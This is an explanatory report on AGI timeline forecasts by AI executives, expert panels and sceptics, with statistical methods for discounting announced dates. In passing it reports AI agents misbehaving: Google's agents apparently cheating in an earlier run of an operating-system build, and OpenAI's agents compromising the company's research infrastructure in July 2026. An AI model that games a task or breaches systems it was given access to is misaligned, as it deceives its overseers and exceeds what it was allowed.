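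| Altman: systems "likely" to find novel insights | End of 2026 | Met in mathematics, if the checked results prove new | OpenAI; Lean for some proofs; few outside experts so far |
| OpenAI: automated research intern (a goal) | September 2026 | Met on its own definition | OpenAI |
| Hassabis: Isomorphic drugs in clinical trials (a hope) | End of 2025 | Missed; moved to the end of 2026 | Anyone, from public trial registers |
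| Klarna: AI does the work of 700 agents | Already true, it said in February 2024 | Partly met; volume held up, quality fell | Klarna |
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs could go | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open | Independent economists |

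## Dates for AGI from executives and from outside forecasters

Amodei's forecast about office jobs depends on a broader one, that AI will soon do almost any mental work as well as people can. He and other executives have also predicted when this level of AI, known as AGI, will arrive. Most of their dates fall between the end of 2026 and the early 2030s, so it is too early to judge them. Of the dates that have already passed, Elon Musk's were the clearest. Outside forecasters mostly expect AGI much later, but they have also made mistakes, often by predicting that advances would come later than they did.

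### The executives' dates

Shane Legg's forecast is the oldest and has changed the least. In 2010, the year he co-founded DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) with Demis Hassabis, Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years, as Hassabis recalls in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. In a blog post at the end of 2011, Legg put it at around 2028, and in 2023 he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by then.

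Hassabis says this assessment hasn't changed since 2010 and that "we're pretty much on track", but his public dates for AGI have moved earlier. In December 2025 he said AGI could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and he repeated the range at Davos in January. In February he told a summit in India that it might come within five years, according to The New Indian Express' *World approaching a 'Threshold Moment' in AI with Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026). By about the end of May he was saying "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year", and in October he gave two to three years. The middle of his range moved from mid-2033 in January to spring 2029 in October, more than four years earlier.

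AI agents improved quickly during 2026, so some of that movement may be a fair response to evidence. But Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AI seriously, so his dates may be partly advocacy. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compared the January and May statements and preferred the slower one. He also predicted that AGI won't arrive this decade.

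Musk's dates have moved later. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, which meant by mid-2025. In March 2024 he wrote on X that it would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Neither forecast came true, and he has since given later dates. At Davos in January 2026 he said there might be "AI that is smarter than any human by the end of this year", and put it at "no later than next year", according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026). In June he said a year or two. In September he said the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, as Jin (2026) reported for a Russian news site in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*. If AI becomes smarter than any single human at the end of 2027, his 2024 forecast will have a slip factor of about two.

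Musk has also postponed his date for a bigger claim, that AI will exceed all human intelligence combined. In 2024 he predicted 2029, and in January 2026 he predicted 2030 or 2031. In July he told The Economist it would happen in "around five years", according to Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026). On 22 November, Mark (2026) wrote in a blog post, *Elon Musk*, that Musk had announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". The attribution is unconfirmed, and even a genuine announcement would not be a test result.

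Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In an October 2024 essay he defined it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so he won't have been wrong if it hasn't arrived by December 2026. Anthropic was firmer in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That prediction is nearly due and looks unlikely to come true. By Anthropic's own account, AI had sped up the company's overall progress by much less than a factor of two as of April 2026, and many copies of the system Amodei described should produce a larger gain.

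Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was possible in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from then would be late 2032. By February 2026 he was talking about two years, according to NDTV's *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways*.

Two other forecasts are easier to check because they concern only one kind of work, AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. OpenAI, which says it reached its research-intern goal in September, is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark's forecast is also easier to judge fairly because his odds leave a roughly 40 percent chance that this won't happen by the end of 2028.

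| Speaker and date said | Date given | Definition used | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2010 and 2011 | About 2028 to 2030 | Human-level AI | Open |
| Musk, July 2020 | Mid-2025 | Vastly smarter than humans | Missed |
| Musk, March 2024 | End of 2025 | Smarter than any single human | Missed |
| Huang, March 2024 | March 2029 | Does well on any test that people take | Open |
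| Altman, September 2024 | "A few thousand days" | Superintelligence | Open |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | "Powerful AI" | Not here yet, but he gave no latest date |
| Amodei, January 2025 | January 2027 to January 2028 | "Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | Open |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Powerful AI" | Open, unlikely |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | 2031 to 2036 | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical ones | Open, but he has since moved it |
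| Musk, January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Smarter than any human | Open |
| Altman, February 2026 | 2028 | Superintelligence | Open |
| Clark, May 2026 | 30 percent by 2027, 60 percent by end of 2028 | AI builds its successor without people | Open |
| Huang, September 2026 | Already here | None given | Disputed |
| OpenAI (a goal) | March 2028 | Automated AI researcher | Open |
| Musk, September 2026 | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Better than people in every field | Open |
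| Hassabis, October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Open |

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide. Four days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplied the chips used to train Astra, posted "AGI has arrived" and mentioned that another 400,000 chips were coming online, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. It was his second such announcement of the year, as the title of TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* indicates.

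Brockman pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the non-profit ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about half a percent. Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores what it learns. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long sessions.

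Many news reports compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The Next Web corrected the comparison in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted to having made it too. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still an eightfold gain.

Whether such a model is AGI depends on the definition. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra did well on efficiency, needing fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels with the more helpful harness. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calling this human parity on the benchmark. But ARC Prize concluded, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It thinks a true AGI should also be able to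 solve the games with the standard harness, and it regards games with fixed rules and goals as much simpler than the real world.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Brockman's claim is unproven by that definition. Much valuable work is physical, and Astra can't do physical work. Astra completed 72.6 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that Astra outperforms the people who do such work for a living.

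Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, used the strictest definition, under which AGI must match every human cognitive ability, so a single counterexample would rule a system out. He told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that no definition is stable enough to determine whether a system is AGI. She is right about loose phrases such as "generally smarter than humans", another of OpenAI's definitions. But people can check whether a system meets a definition that specifies a percentile, a share of tasks and a price, as one panel of forecasters' definition does.

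Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Walsh agreed that the term was marketing and added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Neither Brockman nor Huang tied his announcement to a test that Astra could have failed, so there is no way to judge whether either announcement was right.

### Whether AGI needs a body

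Definitions also differ on whether AGI includes physical skill, which can shift a predicted date by many years. In January 2026 Hassabis said AGI would have to be able to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and would also need "physical intelligence" like that of elite athletes. He said robotics was still a long way from this. His October definition, as given in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), covers only cognition. He proposes an "Einstein Test", in which researchers train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

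If Hassabis still includes physical skill, he is forecasting robots that match elite athletes by about 2029. If he has dropped it, part of the four-year shift in his date came from choosing an easier target, and his new date is weaker evidence of the speed of progress than it seems. In that case, Marcus, who shares the January definition, could also be right that AGI won't arrive this decade even if Hassabis is right that it will, because they would be using the term for different systems.

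### Old forecasts of human-level AI

Sceptics often point out that people have been wrongly predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. They usually cite *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed.

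Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the mistake to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. One clue was that their public dataset didn't record who was an expert. The study therefore doesn't show that expertise is useless for predicting when AGI will arrive, though people still cite it as if it did.

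Collections of public predictions also miss people who don't volunteer one, and those who announce dates tend to be the ones who expect human-level AI soon. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, while most of the better-known public predictions from before 1980 proved too early. Armstrong and Sotala counted Michie's whole survey as one prediction out of 95.

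Today's executives predict AGI in one to five years, rather than the habitual 15 to 25, and Hassabis has moved his date earlier. Past failed predictions are a reason to start out doubtful about anyone's AGI date, but the people who made them had nothing like today's systems, which write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has the best-documented record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and in a few that it would happen "by" a given year.

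In his eighth annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that he had done well but had been "a little too optimistic". He had thought that laboratories might show a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house as early as 2025, but none had. He had also expected companies to offer a conversational agent with real long-term memory by 2025, which he now considers too optimistic. His best forecast about AI was that the field would agree on a "next big thing" between 2023 and 2027, based on already published work. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, became that next big thing in 2023, and the key paper dated from 2017. Brooks acknowledges that he had no idea it would be language models, the development that made executives start naming years for AGI.

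By the middle of 2026, many of Brooks's dates were close enough for him to judge the predictions early. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) closed seven more predictions and left 19 open, none of them due before 2030. Some of these early verdicts are unlikely to be overturned. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent.

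The wording of his predictions makes his record look better. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the technology arrives early, so "no robot butler before 2030" comes true even if nobody ever builds one. His "by" dates are a harder test, and some of them were too optimistic, like the executives' dates that failed. He expected space tourists to be taking short flights more than once a week by 2026, but both companies that sell such flights have paused them.

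Brooks was also far too pessimistic about one important product. He predicted that before 2032 no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area. By his own count, Waymo had services in five major cities in 2025, so he was off by at least seven years. He scores such cases as "hemming and hawing" rather than as plain misses. He uses that category for technology that looks like what companies promised but secretly depends on people, and he cites the remote staff who advise Waymo's cars. Waymo does depend on those staff, but nobody drives the cars and passengers get the ride they paid for, so his prediction was wrong by this report's definition of a robotaxi.

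He may be repeating the mistake with Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that only Waymo and Zoox mattered in the United States and that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". By December Tesla was carrying passengers without monitors in eight metropolitan areas.

Brooks explains his successes by saying that new ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, but people assume they move together. His record on robots supports this. He expects robot dexterity to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and he doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. If he is right about hands, AGI that includes physical skill cannot arrive on Hassabis's schedule, however well software does in mathematics.

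### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

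Reports often leave out the condition on the experts' forecast, which gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80 percent chance that the condition holds gives unconditional chances of about 20, 40 and 60 percent for the same years. That puts even odds in the late 2050s, about 30 years later than the date Hassabis gave in October. These figures are approximate because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

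Some of the gap comes from the definition. To count as AGI for the panel, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would not qualify if it did worse than good diplomats. Panelists were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it does. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel's first results, after readers of the post noticed that one question had also asked people to predict other panelists' judgements.

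The wording can't explain the whole gap, because the panel also expects less than executives do on narrower questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of its forecasts "fall far short of the warnings from AI lab leaders". Still, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous, hard problems in mathematics. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half, so a single median doesn't show how widely their opinions differ.

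The panel's forecasts have moved closer to the executives'. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

### Metaculus and AI 2027

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, moved their dates the other way. At the beginning of 2025, their median date for the "first general AI system" was around 2031. By July 2026 it was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. Their date for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", also moved later, to August 2028.

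Metaculus's criteria for AGI help explain why the forecast date moved later over a year and a half despite rapid progress. The harder question requires a system that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, as well as pass examinations and a long conversational test. A forecaster who became more impressed with chatbots in 2025 could reasonably have moved that date later after seeing how slowly robot hands were improving. The earlier date may also have been too early. Because the Metaculus date is partly a forecast about robots, comparing it with a date from Altman or Amodei is misleading.

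In April 2025, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming in March 2027 and far exceeds human ability by the end of that year. Some of the forecasters thought at the time that later dates were more likely. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

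At that pace, the 23 months from publication to automated programming would stretch to about 35 and end around March 2028, a slip factor of 1.5. This is a much smaller error than Musk made on driverless cars, and the group reported it without being asked. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives slightly shorter timelines than its previous forecast. It defines the programming milestone, an "automated coder", as reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

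### Forecasts of test results

Outside forecasters' predictions of how AI systems will score on tests by a given date can be checked much sooner than their predictions of AGI. In the best-known cases, the forecasters expected slower progress than occurred.

| Forecast | Predicted | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Paid forecasters, August 2021: best score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems | 12.7 percent | 50.3 percent |
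| Forecasting tournament, 2022: chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 percent (superforecasters), 8.6 percent (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Expert panel, April and May 2026: longest software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

The first forecast came from a project that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up at Berkeley. The second came from a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which published the comparison. If forecasters are well calibrated, events they give a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 times, and events they give an 8.6 percent chance about once in 12. One surprise proves little, but it counts more against the superforecasters.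 Their general skill at prediction seems to have helped them less than knowing the field helped the experts.

The third forecast concerns METR's time horizon, which measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The forecast of 3.4 hours by December implied doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's Mythos model more than doubled the record before the survey closed on 11 May. This didn't yet prove the forecast wrong, but it was most of the expected growth, with more than seven months of the year left. In another 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

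Test designers can also mispredict AI performance. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI might solve the games but would need far more exploratory moves than people. On average, Astra used 51.7 percent fewer moves per level than the human baseline.

These examples are as selective as the lists of executives' failures. AI 2027 is a counterexample, since Kokotajlo's group expected faster measurable progress than AI companies achieved. Still, most outsiders have underestimated AI's test scores, which are the narrowest kind of capability claim. Scores can rise very fast when a company can train models on similar problems and check the answers automatically.

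Executives have predicted too early when a machine would have to cope with almost everything, as in Musk's promises about driverless cars and about AI smarter than any human. Brooks's predictions have been about right for robot hands and household robots, and too late for driverless taxis. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system to perform professional tasks, and to do so across every profession in a product people can buy at a limited price. Experts have tended to underestimate progress on the first requirement, while executives have tended to overestimate progress on the second.

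## How far the record justifies discounting an AGI date

Executives' target dates are usually too early, but readers also need to estimate how much later the technology will arrive. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a useful example because it is specific to the month and such a system would probably bring AGI closer under most definitions. A reader can discount the target by counting how often past claims came true, by extending the deadline in line with past delays, or by asking how likely OpenAI would be to make the same claim if it were false.

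### Success rates

The simplest method uses a rule worked out by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has succeeded k times in n independent tries, and nothing else is known about it except that it can both succeed and fail, the chance of success next time is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The added 1 and 2 have the same effect as counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keeps a short record from producing a forecast of 0 or 100 percent.

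By the volunteers' count, Musk met two of his 34 resolved predictions about self-driving Teslas. Laplace's rule gives his next one 3 chances in 36, or about 8 percent. Counting the four partly met predictions as successes raises that to 7 in 36, or 19 percent. (Correcting two of the volunteers' marks, as the Tesla section does, gives 11 and 20 percent.)

About half of Musk's 34 predictions were the same one, so these were not 34 independent tries. If an executive announces every January that a machine will arrive by December, and it arrives in the tenth year, she has one hit and nine misses. Laplace's rule then gives her next prediction a 17 percent chance of being right. If she had instead predicted every month that it would arrive that month, she would have one hit and 119 misses, and the rule would give under 2 percent. The estimate is lower only because she made more announcements, since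 the machine arrived at the same time in both cases.

If the 18 or so forecasts of a self-driving Tesla count as one miss, and the four about a coast-to-coast drive as another, about 14 claims remain. The estimate then rises from 8 to 19 percent, and its standard deviation rises from about 4.5 to 9.5 percentage points. Grouping the claims differently could change these results.

The choice of speaker matters even more. Only three dated claims by Altman or OpenAI can be scored so far. Two came true, provisionally or by the company's own measurements, and one was partly met. Under Laplace's rule, two out of three gives an estimated success rate of 60 percent. That figure is nearly worthless, because the sample is tiny and OpenAI measured some of the results itself. But Musk's 8 percent is no better as a guide to OpenAI, because it reflects a different person's judgement about cars.

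Pooling everyone's claims doesn't solve this. One version of the Keenable list has 23 people with missed AI deadlines, all but one of whom expected things too soon. But a claim that something will happen by a certain date can fail only by being too early, so a list of missed deadlines would look like this even if forecasters were unbiased. The exception, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, had argued that computers could not play competent chess, and he lost to a program in 1967.

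Laplace used his rule of succession to calculate the odds of the sun rising tomorrow from the number of past sunrises. He knew the rule used only that number, and added that anyone who understood what causes day and night should be far more confident of a sunrise. Similarly, a reader who can find out what work OpenAI's agents do each day has better evidence for judging an AGI date than a count of old promises.

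### Slip factors

A slip factor multiplies the wait implied by the speaker's date. OpenAI restated its target on 6 September 2026, 18 months before the deadline. A slip factor of 4, from Musk's promise of a million robotaxis, would extend that wait to six years, and a factor of 5, from his promise of complete autonomy, would extend it to seven and a half.

| Slip factor | Where it comes from | Date, counting from September 2026 | Date, counting from October 2025 |
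|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI's research intern, by its own measurements | March 2028 | March 2028 |
| 2 | Amazon's drones | September 2029 | August 2030 |
| 4 | Tesla's million robotaxis | September 2032 | June 2035 |
| 5 | Tesla's "complete autonomy" | March 2034 | November 2037 |

The last column is there because the target wasn't new. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already given both the September 2026 and March 2028 dates on a livestream in the autumn of 2025. With a factor of 5, counting from the later announcement makes the discounted date more than three and a half years earlier, even though OpenAI had only repeated its target. If it repeats the target again in February 2028, the same factor will give a discounted date of July 2028. The discount shrinks to nothing as the deadline approaches, which is when Musk's forecasts went most wrong.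 It is better to count from when the speaker first gave the date.

Slip factors also leave out the worst failures. Only promises that were eventually kept have a slip factor, so the average excludes Ford's high-volume driverless car and MD Anderson's cancer adviser. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some of the patients are still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, but survival analysis lets them use the fact that each lived at least until the trial ended.

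Suppose a company makes six promises, each for one year ahead. It keeps three of them, after one, two and four years. Of the others, one was still unkept when somebody last checked at three years, and two were still unkept at five. The median slip factor of the kept promises is 2. The Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medical trials, uses all six:

1. At one year the company keeps one promise out of six, so 5/6 of them, or 83 percent, remain unkept.
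2. At two years it keeps one of the five that are left. The unkept share falls to 5/6 × 4/5, or 67 percent.
3. At three years one promise drops out of the count, because nobody knows what happened to it afterwards.
4. At four years the company keeps one of the three promises still under observation, and the share falls to 67 × 2/3, or 44 percent.

The unkept share first drops below half at four years, so the median slip factor is 4, twice what the kept promises suggested.

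This calculation assumes that the promise which dropped out was as likely to be fulfilled later as the ones that stayed in. That is reasonable if it dropped out only because it was recent, but not if the company gave up because the work was going badly, as Ford and GM did with driverless cars. Statisticians would then treat abandonment as a separate outcome with its own probability, because no multiple of the original deadline gives a completion date for a closed project. An AGI forecast is less affected by this problem if it concerns the whole field. Waymo carried on after Cruise shut down, so a prediction that some company would run robotaxis, without naming which, would still have come true, though late.

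### Bayes's rule

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that OpenAI will have its automated researcher by March 2028, and then hears OpenAI announce that target. By Bayes's rule, how much she should change her estimate depends on how likely OpenAI would be to announce the target if it were going to succeed, and how likely if it weren't. Say the probability is 0.9 if it is going to succeed and 0.6 if it isn't, because an ambitious target attracts money and staff either way.

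In 1,000 such situations, OpenAI succeeds in 100 and announces the target in 90 of those. It fails in the other 900 and announces the target in 540 of them. Success follows 90 of the 630 announcements, so an announcement should raise the reader's estimate of success only from 10 percent to about 14 percent. If OpenAI had announced the target in only 90 of the 900 failures, the announcement would have raised the estimate to 50 percent.

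Under the original assumptions, silence is more informative than a claim. If an executive who would normally announce a date doesn't, the probability falls from 10 percent to under 3 percent. This is a good reason to pay attention when an executive moves a date back or admits that progress has been slow, as Zuckerberg did about agents in July 2026.

Agreement among executives is weaker evidence than it seems. If three of them made the claim independently, with the same probabilities, the reader's 10 percent would rise to 27 percent. But they watch the same test results, compete for the same investors, and each have a reason to match the others' dates, so three announcements may provide little more evidence than one.

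The method's weakness is that nobody knows the right figure to use in place of 0.6, because nobody can observe how often OpenAI would make such announcements if its plans were going to fail. A long record helps. Musk predicted full self-driving almost every year for a decade in which it didn't arrive, so the probability that he makes the claim when it is false must be close to 1. His next prediction is therefore about as likely if it is false as if it is true, and the reader's estimate stays at about 10 percent.

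It doesn't fall below 10, and this is where heavy discounters tend to go wrong. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast is useless, but it doesn't make fires less likely. A reader who has learned to ignore a speaker has to go back to the other evidence, such as test results, the work that systems do for ordinary customers, and outside forecasts. (Outside forecasters have already heard the executives' claims, so raising their estimates to take account of those claims counts them twice.)

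*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a sceptic who was right about computer chess and later wrong. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0, and said, "I'd stake my life on it." Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch the following year. The missed 1978 deadline was a poor guide to what computers could do by 1997, though it was fair evidence about the researchers as forecasters.

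### Why the record may carry over to AGI

All three methods assume that promises about cars or cancer software can help us judge promises of AGI. The best reason to think so is that the incentives are much the same. AI companies, like driverless-car companies, need large amounts of money before their most ambitious product can earn any. Predicting an early date helps them raise that money and recruit staff, and executives rarely face legal penalties in the United States for forecasts that turn out wrong.

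Overconfidence may be as much to blame as salesmanship. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) examined more than 13,000 forecasts of stock-market returns by American finance chiefs, each with a range that the forecaster thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the actual return. The return fell inside the range 36 percent of the time. These managers weren't selling anything when they answered, so incentives can't easily explain the error. But they were forecasting the stock market, not their own products, and their ranges were too narrow, which is different from being too optimistic. Their record is therefore a better reason to widen an executive's range of dates than to move the whole range later.

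Companies still present demonstrations as if they were products. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues reported that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Google hadn't said how many attempts the result took or what it counted as human help. It had caught the agents apparently cheating in an earlier run and started again with safeguards, but it didn't check whether the agents in the final run had copied code from the internet, where student operating systems are easy to find. Outsiders couldn't check either, because Google released neither the prompt nor the code. The critics still thought the episode added to the evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck. A Waymo ride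 in 2015 was also real evidence of what the technology could do, but it gave little indication of when the service would reach most cities.

Definitions are at least as loose as they were for "self-driving". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Fortune (2026) described it as a system that could set its own research questions. A supervised assistant that takes on long projects would arguably meet OpenAI's wording, so the company could announce success in March 2028 while its staff still chose what to study. The difference between the two descriptions resembles the gap between a Tesla at Level 2 and one at Level 5, except that no engineering body has published a universally accepted scale for automated researchers.

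### Why it may not

Driverless cars were late mostly because a car has to make almost no serious mistakes before it can run without a driver. A research tool can be much less reliable. If an agent runs ten experiments and nine fail, a researcher can discard those and keep the tenth, provided that checking them takes little time and effort. This difference is the best argument against applying Tesla's slip factors to OpenAI's target. It applies less well to AGI in the broad sense, because nobody could rely on an AI lawyer or accountant that was right one time in ten.

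Software also needs no road permit, so OpenAI can put an agent to work in its own offices on the day it becomes useful. Until June 2026, its agents' total running time across the research organisation was less than its researchers' working time. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Waymo cannot grow that fast because it has to build or buy every car it adds to its fleet. An agent-workday isn't equivalent to a day of a researcher's output, and OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't keep up with such figures.

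A company may have to restrict its AI agents even in its own offices, because an agent whose mistakes are minor in most experiments can still make a serious one. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training.

Readers can also watch progress towards these targets. Outsiders regularly test the length of tasks AI can complete, and OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' use of agents, so the March 2028 target may visibly slip well before the date. One of OpenAI's figures already suggests that it could slip. The company sorted its agents' work into stages of research, from deciding what to study to reporting results. The agents' work grew at every stage between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what they wrote. An automated researcher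 would presumably need to plan well. The measure is crude, since a plan takes fewer words than a program, but it fits OpenAI's expectation that the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and hold back progress.

Finally, OpenAI says it met its research-intern target on time, and Tesla had no comparable success with unsupervised driving. A single success that the company measured itself is thin evidence, but it deserves more weight here than anything in Musk's record because it involves the right company and nearly the right technology.

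The incentives behind the earlier promises apply almost fully to AGI dates, but the technical causes of delay apply only in part. A slip factor of 4 or 5 is probably too high for a research assistant that people supervise inside the company that built it. It may be about right for AI that has to work alone in most professions, because that work requires a kind of reliability that Tesla's cars lacked, which is why they still had human supervisors.

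### Statements that cost the speaker something

An executive who stands to gain from an early AGI date may give one whether or not she believes it. She is less likely to say something against her own interests unless she believes it, so such a statement deserves more weight. In 2026, some of the people building AI systems called for slower development, and Fortune reported OpenAI's progress alongside a warning from Pachocki about the dangers.

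A company that calls for a slowdown gives up less than it seems to. A rule that slows every company equally keeps the leader ahead, and warning that a product may be dangerously capable also advertises its capability. Readers can therefore learn more from what the company has actually given up than from its call to slow down.

In July, after discovering the compromised infrastructure, OpenAI spent two weeks without reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. The computing power it used for such training fell sharply. The restrictions it placed on its Astra models on 7 August had a much smaller effect. In the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2 percent, but researchers moved to other models, whose allotment rose by 17.2 percent. That increase made up about 85 percent of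 the loss, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI itself concluded that computing power restricted in one place naturally shifts to other uses.

The July pause is decent evidence that OpenAI's leaders took the risk from their models seriously. It isn't evidence of when those models will do all of a researcher's work, because a system can be good enough to break into a computer network and still be poor at choosing experiments. Sacrifices like the pause help a reader rule out salesmanship, but sincere people can still be too optimistic. GM spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise, a strong sign that it believed in the project, and its dates were still wrong.

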